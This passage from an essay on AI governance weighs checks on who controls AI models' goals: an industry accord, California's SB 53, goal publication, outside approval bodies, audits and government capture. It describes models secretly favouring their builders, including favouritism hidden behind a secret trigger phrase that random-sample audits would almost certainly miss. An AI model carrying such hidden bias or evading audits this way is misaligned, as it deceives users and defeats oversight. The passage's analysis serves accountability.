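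It is too early to judge how well the companies will carry out the AI accord. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

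State law is compulsory but has a similar gap. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report such dangers. But it doesn't require an independent audit, and it lets the developer decide whom a model obeys. Its list of dangers includes a model escaping its developer's control, but not the developer's control itself.

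### Proposed safeguards

Several proposals would restrain builders more directly. The table shows who has supported each one and how far it had got by December 2026.

| Safeguard | Main supporters | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published goals | Several AI developers | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publish some of their models' principles or instructions, by choice |
| Fixed expiry on builders' authority | Bebchuk and Kastiel, for founders' votes; Yudkowsky, who would end programmers' special role at launch | No leading developer has publicly set a date |
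| Approval by an outside body | Anthropic and OpenAI, for choosing directors | Neither company's outside body has a published right to approve every change to a model's goals |
| Audits for hidden favouritism | Davidson and colleagues | The accord's audits do not single it out |
| Outside evaluators | The accord's signatories | Companies due to hire auditors by 31 December |

Publishing an AI's goals is the easiest of these checks, and it lets users compare the AI's behaviour with them. But published goals can be an incomplete guide to that behaviour, as Grok's searches for Musk's opinions suggest. Publication would work better if companies also had to disclose every change and who approved it, as listed companies already do with their charters.

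When a founder's extra votes expire on a set date, the other shareholders already have votes of their own. If a builder's authority over an AI expired the same way, someone else would need to take it over, or nobody could correct the AI's mistakes. A builder whose authority ended in two years might also rush to launch an AI with permanent goals before then, much as a founder may sell his company before his votes lapse. An expiry date would therefore need to come with a rule against launching an AI with permanent goals.

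The strongest objection to an outside body is Fried and Reiter's case against guardians who answer to nobody. They predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors can't remove, so regulators should not count on companies to do so voluntarily.

Their other examples are more encouraging. They note that the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk have outside investors but are controlled by bodies with a mission, though those missions largely agree with investors' interests. Outside control seems to last when it costs investors little. A body whose only role was to approve changes to an AI's goals might fit this pattern, because most changes would not affect profits much. It would mainly conflict with investors when a company wanted its AI to favour the company, which is when the public would most need it.

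Fan and Nguyen propose a less independent version, in which corporate law would require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. The accord's signatories have promised such a committee voluntarily, but a founder who elects the directors can choose the committee's members either way.

Auditors who test a model on random conversations can miss hidden favouritism if it is rare. Suppose a model favours its builder in one conversation in a million. An auditor who tested 100,000 random conversations would have about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need to test about three million for a 95% chance. If the favouritism appeared only after a secret phrase, random testing would almost certainly miss it. Auditors could instead examine the training data and the records of who changed it, but only if the company kept those records and handed them over.

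Outside evaluators depend on the company for access, and it may also pay them. They could be more useful if a regulator appointed them and they could report to it directly. But they would still need a rule to enforce, and no American law yet limits how far an AI may favour its builder.

### Could a government capture the outside body?

A body strong enough to stop a founder from rewriting an AI's goals would be worth capturing, and a government has more means to capture it than anyone else. Davidson and colleagues' warning about AI-enabled coups covers heads of state as well as the leaders of AI projects. Even without planning a coup, a government could want goals that favour its own country. In October 2026, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and make sure that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to the announcement quoted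 in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Officials with that task would not be neutral judges of whether an AI should treat all countries alike.

Private bodies are not fully separate from government either. Of the four people Lichtenberg lists as holding seats on Anthropic's trust in October, Ben Bernanke used to run the Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank and once advised a senator, and Christopher Stubbs belongs to a group of scientists who advise the government. Their experience may make them better trustees, and nothing suggests that anyone has captured them. But people who understand these risks and have never worked with the state are hard to find.

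One check is to require both the builders and an outside body, such as a government, to approve any change. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the builders will try to rewrite the goals in their own favour and, independently, a 20% chance that the government will. If either could act alone, the chance that at least one would try is 28%. If each needed the other's consent, the chance that both would want an abusive change is 2%. But good changes would also need two approvals, and if each side independently and wrongly rejected one useful correction in ten, 19% of them would fail.

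The weak point in this calculation is independence. A government that regulates a company and buys its products can put pressure on the company's founders, and both may prefer an AI that serves them at everyone else's expense. Adding members chosen by other countries or by courts would make such a bargain harder to reach, but would also slow each correction.

Another reply is to let the outside body reject changes but never propose them, in the spirit of Yudkowsky's rule that programmers may have an off switch but no steering wheel. A government that captured this body could not add a clause, but it could block the removal of any existing one, including one that favoured the builders or the government itself. The body would therefore also need to approve the first version of the goals, before the AI became powerful enough to give anyone a reason to keep them unchanged.
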